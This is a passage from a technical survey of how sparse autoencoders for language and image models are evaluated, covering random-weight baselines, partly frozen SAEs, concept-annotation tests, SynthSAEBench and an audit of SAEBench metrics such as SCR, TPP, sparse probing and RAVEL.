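The probe's predictions of direction look worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero effect for a latent that fires only earlier in the prompt. It also typically overstated the size of the steering effect by a factor of 20 or more.

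The two methods also pick different latents. Guo and colleagues took candidates from a statistical method for finding important latents and looked for the one with the largest steering effect. In 28 comparisons, the attribution ranked that latent first 16 times, the statistical method 3 times and the probe coefficient once. But a large effect is not always the desired one, because the measure is based on the probability of one specific answer, which a latent could change by disrupting the model in general.

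This is consistent with Jørgensen and Hansen's results, because the proof shows only that observational scores can mislead. A latent that fires throughout posts about baseball may well be one that the model uses to write about baseball, but the evidence for that came from steering the model, not from the F1 score used to find the latent.

Gradients describe the effects of small changes, so they can be less accurate for the large changes that steering often uses. When Guo and colleagues pushed latents to their highest observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that strength, the prediction was off by more than half the size of the real effect for most latents, so an evaluator has to test strong steering directly.

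## Random baselines: do the scores detect learning at all?

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what an SAE would score if either it or the subject model had learned nothing. Two groups have measured this for language models. Explanation scores were often about as high for models with random weights as for trained ones, and SAEs with partly random weights came close to fully trained SAEs on several tests. But other measures do differ between trained and random models, and the partly random SAEs still learned a good deal.

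### Removing the learning

A null model is a version of a system that lacks the property researchers want to measure. If a high score shows that an SAE found something the subject model learned, the score should fall when the subject model has learned nothing.

Researchers can test whether a score depends on what the subject model learned by randomising that model's weights and then training an SAE on it normally. Simon and Zou did this with their protein model. Lu and colleagues randomised the SAE instead, which tests whether the score depends on what the SAE learned.

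A score that stays high in such a test has at least three possible explanations:

- The text has structure of its own, such as recurring words, that survives even in a random network and that any sparse code will pick up.
- The test is too easy, so latents of little value can pass it.
- SAEs learn little, so removing their learning costs them little.

Only the third would be a failure of SAEs themselves.

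### Transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the subject model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each.

| Version | What remains of the training |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Randomised except embeddings | The input and output vectors for each token, and the mean and variance of every other weight matrix |
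| Fully randomised | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Step 0 | Nothing; these are the weights from before training |
| Noise control | All the weights, but a new random vector replaces each token's input vector every time the token occurs |

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on 100 million tokens for each version. They used Llama 3.1 70B to generate explanations for 100 latents per SAE, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Results were similar with detection scoring and with SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens. In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one.

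Llama probably used the explanations, because if it had relied on the cues that Chen found in fuzzing passages, it should have scored well on the noise control too.

Explanation scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. Heap and colleagues trained a very small SAE on Pythia-1B, with k = 4 and only twice as many latents as the activation vector has entries. Its reconstructions were clearly worse than those of the normal SAEs, but its explanation scores were similar.

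### Latents for single words

The randomised models did differ from the trained ones in how many different tokens activated a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on a given token, in the examples that activate it most. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1.

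Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in randomised models. The noise control had high entropy and low explanation scores because its latents fired on many unrelated tokens. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations.

For example, one latent in the Step 0 version of Pythia-6.9B fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, Asics shoes and medical simulators. The latent represents the word and not any of its meanings, but a scorer can still predict its activations easily because it only has to look for "trainers".

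A random network can produce such latents because it preserves differences between its inputs. Suppose an input vector x is a sparse combination of directions, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is as sparse as before, so an SAE can still find a direction for "trainers". Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random nonlinear networks could preserve sparse structure and even make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which of these effects explains the results for Pythia.

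One commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* also argued that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, so similar scores reveal a weakness in the test. The thread quotes a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. Many latents fired on single tokens such as "span" and "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them.

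Tests that use labelled concepts give stronger evidence that the scores detect learning. In an appendix to SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs for the trained Pythia-1B with SAEs for its untrained Step 0 version. The trained model's SAEs did better on most of these tests, especially sparse probing and the removal of spurious correlations. The exception was targeted probe perturbation, where the untrained model's SAEs scored higher. Comparisons between subject models need some caution, because a score also depends on how easily each model's activations can be separated.

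*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar gap for features read directly from the entries of the activation vector, without an SAE. Scores were between 0.76 and 0.84 for three trained models, and between 0.60 and 0.68 for the same architectures with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings, which again points to structure in the input.

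Heap and colleagues' results therefore support the first two explanations: text has structure that survives in a random network, and explanation scores fully reward finding it. The results provide little evidence about whether SAEs learn, because the SAE was fully trained in every version. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models have learned.

### SAEs with random parts

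Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained subject model and randomised part of the SAE (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). They trained three such baselines on the same data as ordinary SAEs.

- A Frozen Decoder SAE keeps its random initial directions. Only the encoder, which determines when each latent fires, can learn.
- A Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.
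- A Frozen Encoder SAE keeps its random encoder weights, which largely fixes the texts that activate each latent. It can learn only its activation threshold and its decoder.

The main model studied was Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, with 73,728 latents per SAE. The paper's summary compares the baselines with trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder, and the other two baseline scores come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 show that no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure.

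| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The table shows averages over three random seeds. It omits interpretability because Korznikov and colleagues measured that in a single run, using detection on 200 latents per SAE with GPT-4o-mini as explainer and scorer.

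Some of the scores are less impressive when compared with what an SAE could get without learning anything. On the editing test, SAEBench's RAVEL, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the chosen fact but would preserve the others. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than that, while the trained SAE and the Soft-Frozen Decoder are clearly better.

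At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, while the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. The baselines' similar scores are uninformative at these two layers because the trained SAEs had almost no success there.

For probing, the Frozen Encoder's 0.64 is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues found for single entries of the activation vector at the same layer. This makes sense because a random encoder reads arbitrary directions in a trained model's activations, and some will be related to the labels. Korznikov and colleagues argue that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The gap widened to 0.12 when the probe could use five latents.

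The trained SAEs also scored significantly better than the baselines in most comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons for each measure, covering two SAE designs and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for single-latent probing and 20 for editing. They did not report a correction for multiple tests. But with only three seeds per SAE, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

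### How random are the baselines?

Explanation scores and probing results depend only on when and how strongly a latent fires, and the encoder determines both. The Frozen Decoder and the Soft-Frozen Decoder have fully trained encoders, so their high scores on these tests do not show that a latent can pass without learning. The Frozen Encoder is the fairer null model here, and it scored much worse on interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

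The limit on the Soft-Frozen Decoder also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that such an SAE can represent a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent can be useful without an exact match.

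Even the Frozen Decoder's directions contained some information about Gemma. For the main results, Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations, so they tended to point where the activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly at random, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and probing accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the 0.8 limit because ordinary SAEs seemed to learn without their decoder directions moving far. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points. The researchers suggest that SAEs may reduce their error mainly by slightly adjusting random directions. If so, SAEs would learn little about individual features.

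Repeated training runs provide evidence against this as a general account. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. On average, a latent had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other SAEs. If two latents started in unrelated directions and moved as far towards the same feature as the Soft-Frozen limit allows, their cosine would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Most latents in these SAEs therefore probably moved much further than that limit. These SAEs were narrower than the Gemma SAEs and were trained on a smaller model, so the Gemma latents may have moved less.

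Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing the latents that recurred in nearly every run harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing even four times as many that almost never recurred. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had high detection scores, but their latents did not recur between runs. So recurrence may reveal learning in the subject model that explanation scores do not detect.

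Another way to test whether the scores detect learning is to give the SAE less training data. In two comparisons in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), explanation scores rose from 0.69 for SAEs trained on 5 million tokens to about 0.78 for SAEs trained on 500 million. But single-latent probing got slightly worse with more data, and the RAVEL editing score stayed at 0.49, about what an edit with no effect would score.

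Given these weaknesses in the baselines, the Gemma results mostly support the explanation that the tests are too easy. SAEs with much worse reconstructions still received substantial scores on probing and editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing them separately on each measure.

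### Recovering features that are known to exist

Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on synthetic data gives more direct evidence that SAEs can learn little about the true features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors, each combining an average of 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs failed because of how they learned. TopK also did best when some features were much more common than others, but it still missed more than half of the features.

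However, the features occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, and the ranking of the designs did not carry over to Gemma. On Gemma, partly frozen SAEs were about as competitive with fully trained ones for TopK as for the other designs. But TopK again recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, whose invented features are correlated.

### Tests that a random SAE fails

Some tests do separate trained SAEs from random ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two collections of images whose contents people had labelled. The labels in one cover attributes of birds, such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and those in the other cover the objects in everyday scenes. They studied SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used image models.

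For each label, the researchers search for the set of up to three latents that best matches it. They count the label as detected if any latent in the set fires. The MATCHScore is the average F1 score over all labels.

A high MATCHScore could still come from a coincidence, such as a latent that responds to water and therefore matches a label for ducks. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one property. A bird's plain breast might become spotted, for example, while its pose and background stay the same. They then calculate

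TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in whether the latents for the added property fire, and Δ_rem is the same for the property removed. Suppose that, in 100 pairs, the "spotted" latents switch on in 40 and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.35. If the "plain" latents switch off in 30 and on in 5, Δ_rem is −0.25 and the score is 0.60.

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations, using CLIP as the subject model.

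| Measure | What it assesses | Result for the random controls |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Match between latents and human labels | Clear drop |
| TAPAScore | Response to a change in one property | Drop to near zero |
| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little change |
| FMS | How well latents predict labels | Little change for birds, drop for everyday scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay close together | Higher for the untrained SAE, lower for random activations |

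The untrained SAE may score better on CKNNA because random projections tend to preserve distances, so similar images stay close together without training. MS and FMS describe single latents, but Klotz and colleagues averaged them over whole SAEs, which the metrics' designers had not intended.

The drops in MATCHScore and TAPAScore are good evidence that SAEs learn something people would recognise. They also show that a test with a detailed human reference can detect this learning. Similarly, in protein models, Lu and colleagues' untrained SAE had far fewer latents that matched an annotation than their trained SAEs did.

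A match can be unreliable even when the SAE passes this control. Larger untrained SAEs had higher MATCHScores because they offered more latents to choose from, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE when they compare sizes. Even after this correction, the MATCHScore of TopK SAEs on the bird images kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger SAEs matched more labels, but their matching latents responded less reliably when the property changed.

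The control was also easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, because none of the untrained SAE's weights were trained. A Frozen Decoder SAE, whose encoder is trained, might get a much higher MATCHScore. CLIP also kept its trained weights, so the experiment does not show whether the two scores would fall for an SAE trained on an image model with random weights, the equivalent of Heap and colleagues' test.

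## An audit of the benchmarks, using data whose features are known

Random baselines can show that a test is too easy, but not whether it ranks better SAEs above worse ones. Checking the ranking requires SAEs of known quality. *SynthSAEBench* makes this possible with artificial activations built from known features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used it and repeated tests on real SAEs to audit six of the evaluations in SAEBench. Sparse probing did fairly well. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which both measure the effect of deleting latents tied to a concept, did badly enough that Chanin recommends against using them. Few scores from any of the evaluations could reliably distinguish similar SAEs.

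### An artificial model with 16,384 features

In SynthSAEBench, a program that generates activation vectors takes the place of the language model. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. For each vector, the program decides which features are present, gives each a strength and adds up their directions:

a = Σ cᵢ dᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if the feature is absent) and b is a constant. Each vector contains 34 features on average. The most common occur in up to 40% of vectors and the rarest in about 0.05%.

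The features also have three properties that make them harder to recover:

- Their directions overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. The designers estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.
- Most of them form a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, which contain 10,880 features, and each parent has four children. A child can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.
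- Some tend to occur together for reasons other than the hierarchy.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because SAEs for language models probably also have too few latents for all the features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU, so researchers can repeat an experiment several times.

### Two measures of recovery

The first measure, GT-MCC (ground-truth mean correlation coefficient), assesses the decoder. It pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs:

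GT-MCC = (1/L) Σ |cos(wⱼ, dₘ₍ⱼ₎)|

L is the number of latents, wⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j, and m(j) is the feature paired with it. An algorithm finds the pairing with the highest average. Suppose there are two latents and two features, with these cosine similarities:

| | "Animal" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Latent B | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both latents are closest to "animal", and their average similarity to it is 0.85, but only one of them can be paired with it. The best pairing is B with "animal" and A with "dog", which gives a GT-MCC of 0.75. Learning the same feature twice therefore adds little to an SAE's score.

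The second measure, GT-F1, scores how well each latent's firing predicts the presence of a feature. It matches each latent with its closest feature, computes F1 for the pair, and averages the scores over all latents.

A perfect SAE scores 1 on both GT-F1 and GT-MCC, but the two measures can rank imperfect ones differently. In Chanin's SAEs, GT-F1 fell as L0 rose for most designs, because the extra firings lowered precision, while GT-MCC stayed level or rose slightly. The best L0 therefore depends on whether the user cares more about the directions or the firings, even when all the features are known.

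### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

The designers trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures of recovery, with a peak GT-F1 of about 0.88, but they reconstructed poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost identically at an L0 of 20 to 25. Ordinary classifiers trained on the correct labels had an average F1 of 0.974, and none of the SAEs came close to that. Kantamneni and colleagues had found a similar gap in a language model.

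Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but recovered the features poorly. They have no separate encoder. They pick the latent whose direction best fits the activation vector, subtract that latent's contribution, and repeat this on the remainder, for k steps in total.

To find out why Matching Pursuit did so badly, the designers varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As expected, the other SAEs then explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, while its GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell. Each latent it picks can correct errors left by earlier picks, so it can reconstruct its input well from latents that do not match the features present. Greater overlap between the directions gives it more ways to do this.

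The ranking of the other designs is less certain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a second run on the same benchmark with different training settings. With k = 20, the average similarity between true features and latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, which had ranked first in the first study. The first study did not include TopK. It also used a special loss to revive dead latents in its Matryoshka SAEs, and a one-to-one pairing that the second study's measure does not require. Any of these differences in training and measurement could have contributed to Matryoshka's lower rank. Even when the true features are known, the results still depend on how well each design was trained.

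### Running the same test five times

Chanin helped develop both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench. His first check did not require known features. He ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents. Since the SAE did not change, any variation in its score must come from the evaluation. He calls this variation reseed noise.

The noise determines how large a difference between two SAEs has to be before it means anything. If one run has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of s√2. Because s is itself an estimate from only five runs, the usual 95% test multiplies this by 2.78:

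smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93 s

| Test | Average score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
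| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The sae-probes test is a newer version of sparse probing. It uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of SAEBench's original five, and it tunes each classifier by cross-validation.

Suppose a new SAE scores 0.012 higher than an old one on sae-probes, explanation score and TPP with 50 deletions. The gain on sae-probes is above the threshold of 0.008, so it probably reflects a real difference. The gain in explanation score is below the threshold of 0.016 and could be noise. The gain on TPP is far too small to show that the new SAE is better. The old SAE scores 0.094, and the new one would need about 0.177, almost twice as much.

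Averaging over 1,000 latents keeps the explanation score stable between runs here, even though van der Ben and colleagues found large swings in the scores of single latents.

Averaging several runs of a test lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, it falls to about 2.3 s with three runs per SAE and 1.5 s with five. (He gives 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which do not follow from the formula.) The threshold also varies between SAEs by more than the factor of two he mentions. For TPP with 50 deletions, s was 0.003 on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.025 on a narrower Gemma Scope SAE, so the threshold ranges from 0.01 to 0.10. A researcher with a close result should measure the noise on the SAEs being compared.

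### Scores that fall during training

A score can be repeatable and still not measure an SAE's quality. If it does measure quality, it should normally rise as the SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each on 1.5 billion tokens, and tested them at 27 points during training.

Most scores rose, including sae-probes, explanation scores and RAVEL, but SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test deleted 500 latents. TPP also fell with 50 or 100 deletions, although it rose with 10 or fewer. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at its standard setting of 10 deletions. The steeper of these two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the period measured, three times the smallest reliable difference.

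Chanin writes that the declines at 500 deletions imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. His data don't establish this, because he left the untrained starting point out of this analysis. In a separate check with 10 deletions, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both tests.

The declines could also have a less damaging explanation. An SAE might gradually concentrate the information about a profession in a few latents. Deleting those latents would then have a more specific effect than before, but deleting 500 would also remove hundreds that represent other things, and TPP subtracts the damage to other classes. This would fit TPP's rise when few latents were deleted and its fall when many were, but it would not explain why SCR fell with only 10 deletions.

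Chanin also used these SAEs to measure discriminability, which is how well a test tells SAEs apart. He divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for explanation scores. For SCR at its standard setting, it was at least 3.5. SCR separated these SAEs more consistently than explanation scores did, so the main doubt about it is what it measures.

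### Four versions of one design

Those four SAEs were deliberately very different. More often, SAE researchers compare small changes to one design, so Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes they sampled at each training step. He trained each version three times from different random seeds, on 300 million tokens, and tested all 12 SAEs repeatedly during training.

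For each score, he calculated the share of the variance due to the version:

share = V_version / (V_version + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

V_version is the variance between the averages of the four versions, V_seed is the variance between training runs of the same version, and V_checkpoint is the variance within a run. With pure noise, the share would exceed 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

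Only 7 of 34 scores exceeded 0.20. Four of these measure reconstruction or the proportion of latents that are alive. The other three are sae-probes with one latent (0.27), sae-probes with five (0.25) and RAVEL (0.25). For SCR at its standard setting, the version accounted for 9% of the variance, and the seed and checkpoint accounted for the rest. A researcher who trained each version once and compared them on SCR would pick a winner mostly by luck.

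Each of the three seeds produced a different winner on nine of the 34 scores, including the standard versions of SCR and TPP and sparse probing with one latent. That is fewer than expected by chance. If all four versions were equally likely to win, three different winners would occur 38% of the time, or on about 13 scores if the scores were independent.

The tests also ranked the SAEs differently. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka versions. The correlation between sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten was even negative, at −0.4.

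However, nobody knows how much these four versions differ in feature quality, and a test cannot separate SAEs that are equally good. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order for every seed, but it is a poor guide to feature quality. The experiment therefore cannot show that the tests missed a real difference, though it does show that a published difference between such close variants is not credible without several training runs.

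### Comparing the scores with the truth

For the third part of the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven values of L0, and built artificial versions of three tests. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both present. The TPP tasks use four children of the same parent in place of four professions, and the SCR tasks use pairs of features from different trees. The table gives the rank correlation between test scores and the two measures of recovery.

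| Test | GT-MCC | GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing for single features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing for combined features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | −0.64 | −0.42 |

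Sparse probing tracked GT-MCC reasonably well. It also passed a control with rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn, where the correlations were mostly weak or negative. However, its scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP at its standard setting of 10 deletions was unrelated to GT-MCC, and SAEs with a higher GT-F1 tended to score lower on TPP. TPP's correlation with GT-MCC was higher for the rare features in the control than for those the SAEs were supposed to have learned, the opposite of what a good test would produce.

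The case against SCR depends on the number of deletions. With 500, better SAEs clearly scored worse, while with 10, SCR correlated with GT-MCC as well as some versions of sparse probing did. But Chanin also tested a perfect SAE, whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR. He does not explain why. Perhaps a perfect SAE needs only one or two deletions to remove the unwanted feature, so the other eight or nine remove features that the classifier needs.

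Chanin's other evidence against the standard setting is less convincing. SCR's correlation with GT-MCC was 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10 on three variants of the artificial model, a range he considers far too wide to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so even the gap between 0.90 and −0.10 is not statistically significant.

### Tests that ignore the decoder

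Another control shows a drawback of simply dropping SCR and TPP. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired on the same texts but had another latent's direction. He also built an SAE with random weights and the same L0.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
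| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The first three tests use only the latents' firing, so they cannot detect that every direction is wrong. This matters for steering a model or editing the information it stores, because both depend on the directions. Without SCR and TPP, RAVEL is the only one of the six audited evaluations that would detect this error.

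The random SAE did worse than the original on all six tests, though its 0.74 on sparse probing could pass for a modest success.

### What this means for claims that one design is better

Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs best on five SAEBench metrics, including SCR and TPP. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that Chanin's audit weakens comparisons based on those two metrics, but that RAVEL and absorption still support Matryoshka SAEs. RAVEL's overall score passed the checks that Chanin could apply to it. He did not audit absorption because that metric diagnoses one specific failure.

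Reseed noise is unlikely to explain Matryoshka's 30–40% lead on SCR. At a score of about 0.26, typical of the Gemma Scope SAE with 20 deletions, the lead is at least 0.08, and the smallest reliable difference is about 0.03. But a higher SCR score may not mean better features. The claim that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption than ReLU SAEs is therefore still supported, but a 0.01 rise in SCR is almost no evidence that a new penalty improves an SAE.

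Researchers still use the two tests. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reports both, with between 2 and 100 deletions. Readers can give more weight to TPP scores with fewer deletions, where they at least rose during training, but those scores are small and noisy.

### From artificial data to language models

Chanin could not test explanation scores or RAVEL against known features, because explanations require real text and RAVEL requires a language model that answers questions. The good results for these two metrics therefore show that their scores are repeatable and improve with training, but not that the scores reflect how well an SAE recovers true features. All the SAEs he followed through training came from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the four very different ones were each trained only once.

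The artificial model's features are linear directions by design, but some concepts in a language model may not have that form. The designers also had to guess at realistic settings for the number of features and how strongly they overlap and correlate. They describe SynthSAEBench as a minimum standard because an SAE that fails when its basic assumption holds is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is sound only if the other settings are no harder than in real models. For example, if the artificial features overlap more than Gemma's do, an SAE could fail the benchmark and still work on Gemma.

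Success on the benchmark is no guarantee either, as Chanin found when he had Claude Opus 4.6 run experiments to improve SAEs' scores. The forum post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how Claude proposed changes, trained SAEs and built on what worked. Within about two days, GT-F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised classifiers, and GT-MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The maximum GT-MCC for an SAE of this width may be about 0.87, which Chanin got by training only a decoder on the true activations.

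One of the main changes was an encoder that refines its estimate of the activations over several steps. With more than about three steps, it explained more variance but recovered the true features less well, much as Matching Pursuit had. On language models, the version that worked best on the artificial data seemed to stop working, and the effect of a milder version was hard to distinguish from noise. Chanin suspected that Claude had partly fitted its changes to the one artificial model it was using.

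He could not answer the question with SAEBench because TPP might rise while SCR fell, and testing a single change properly, with several seeds and L0 values, could cost more than $1,000 in computing.
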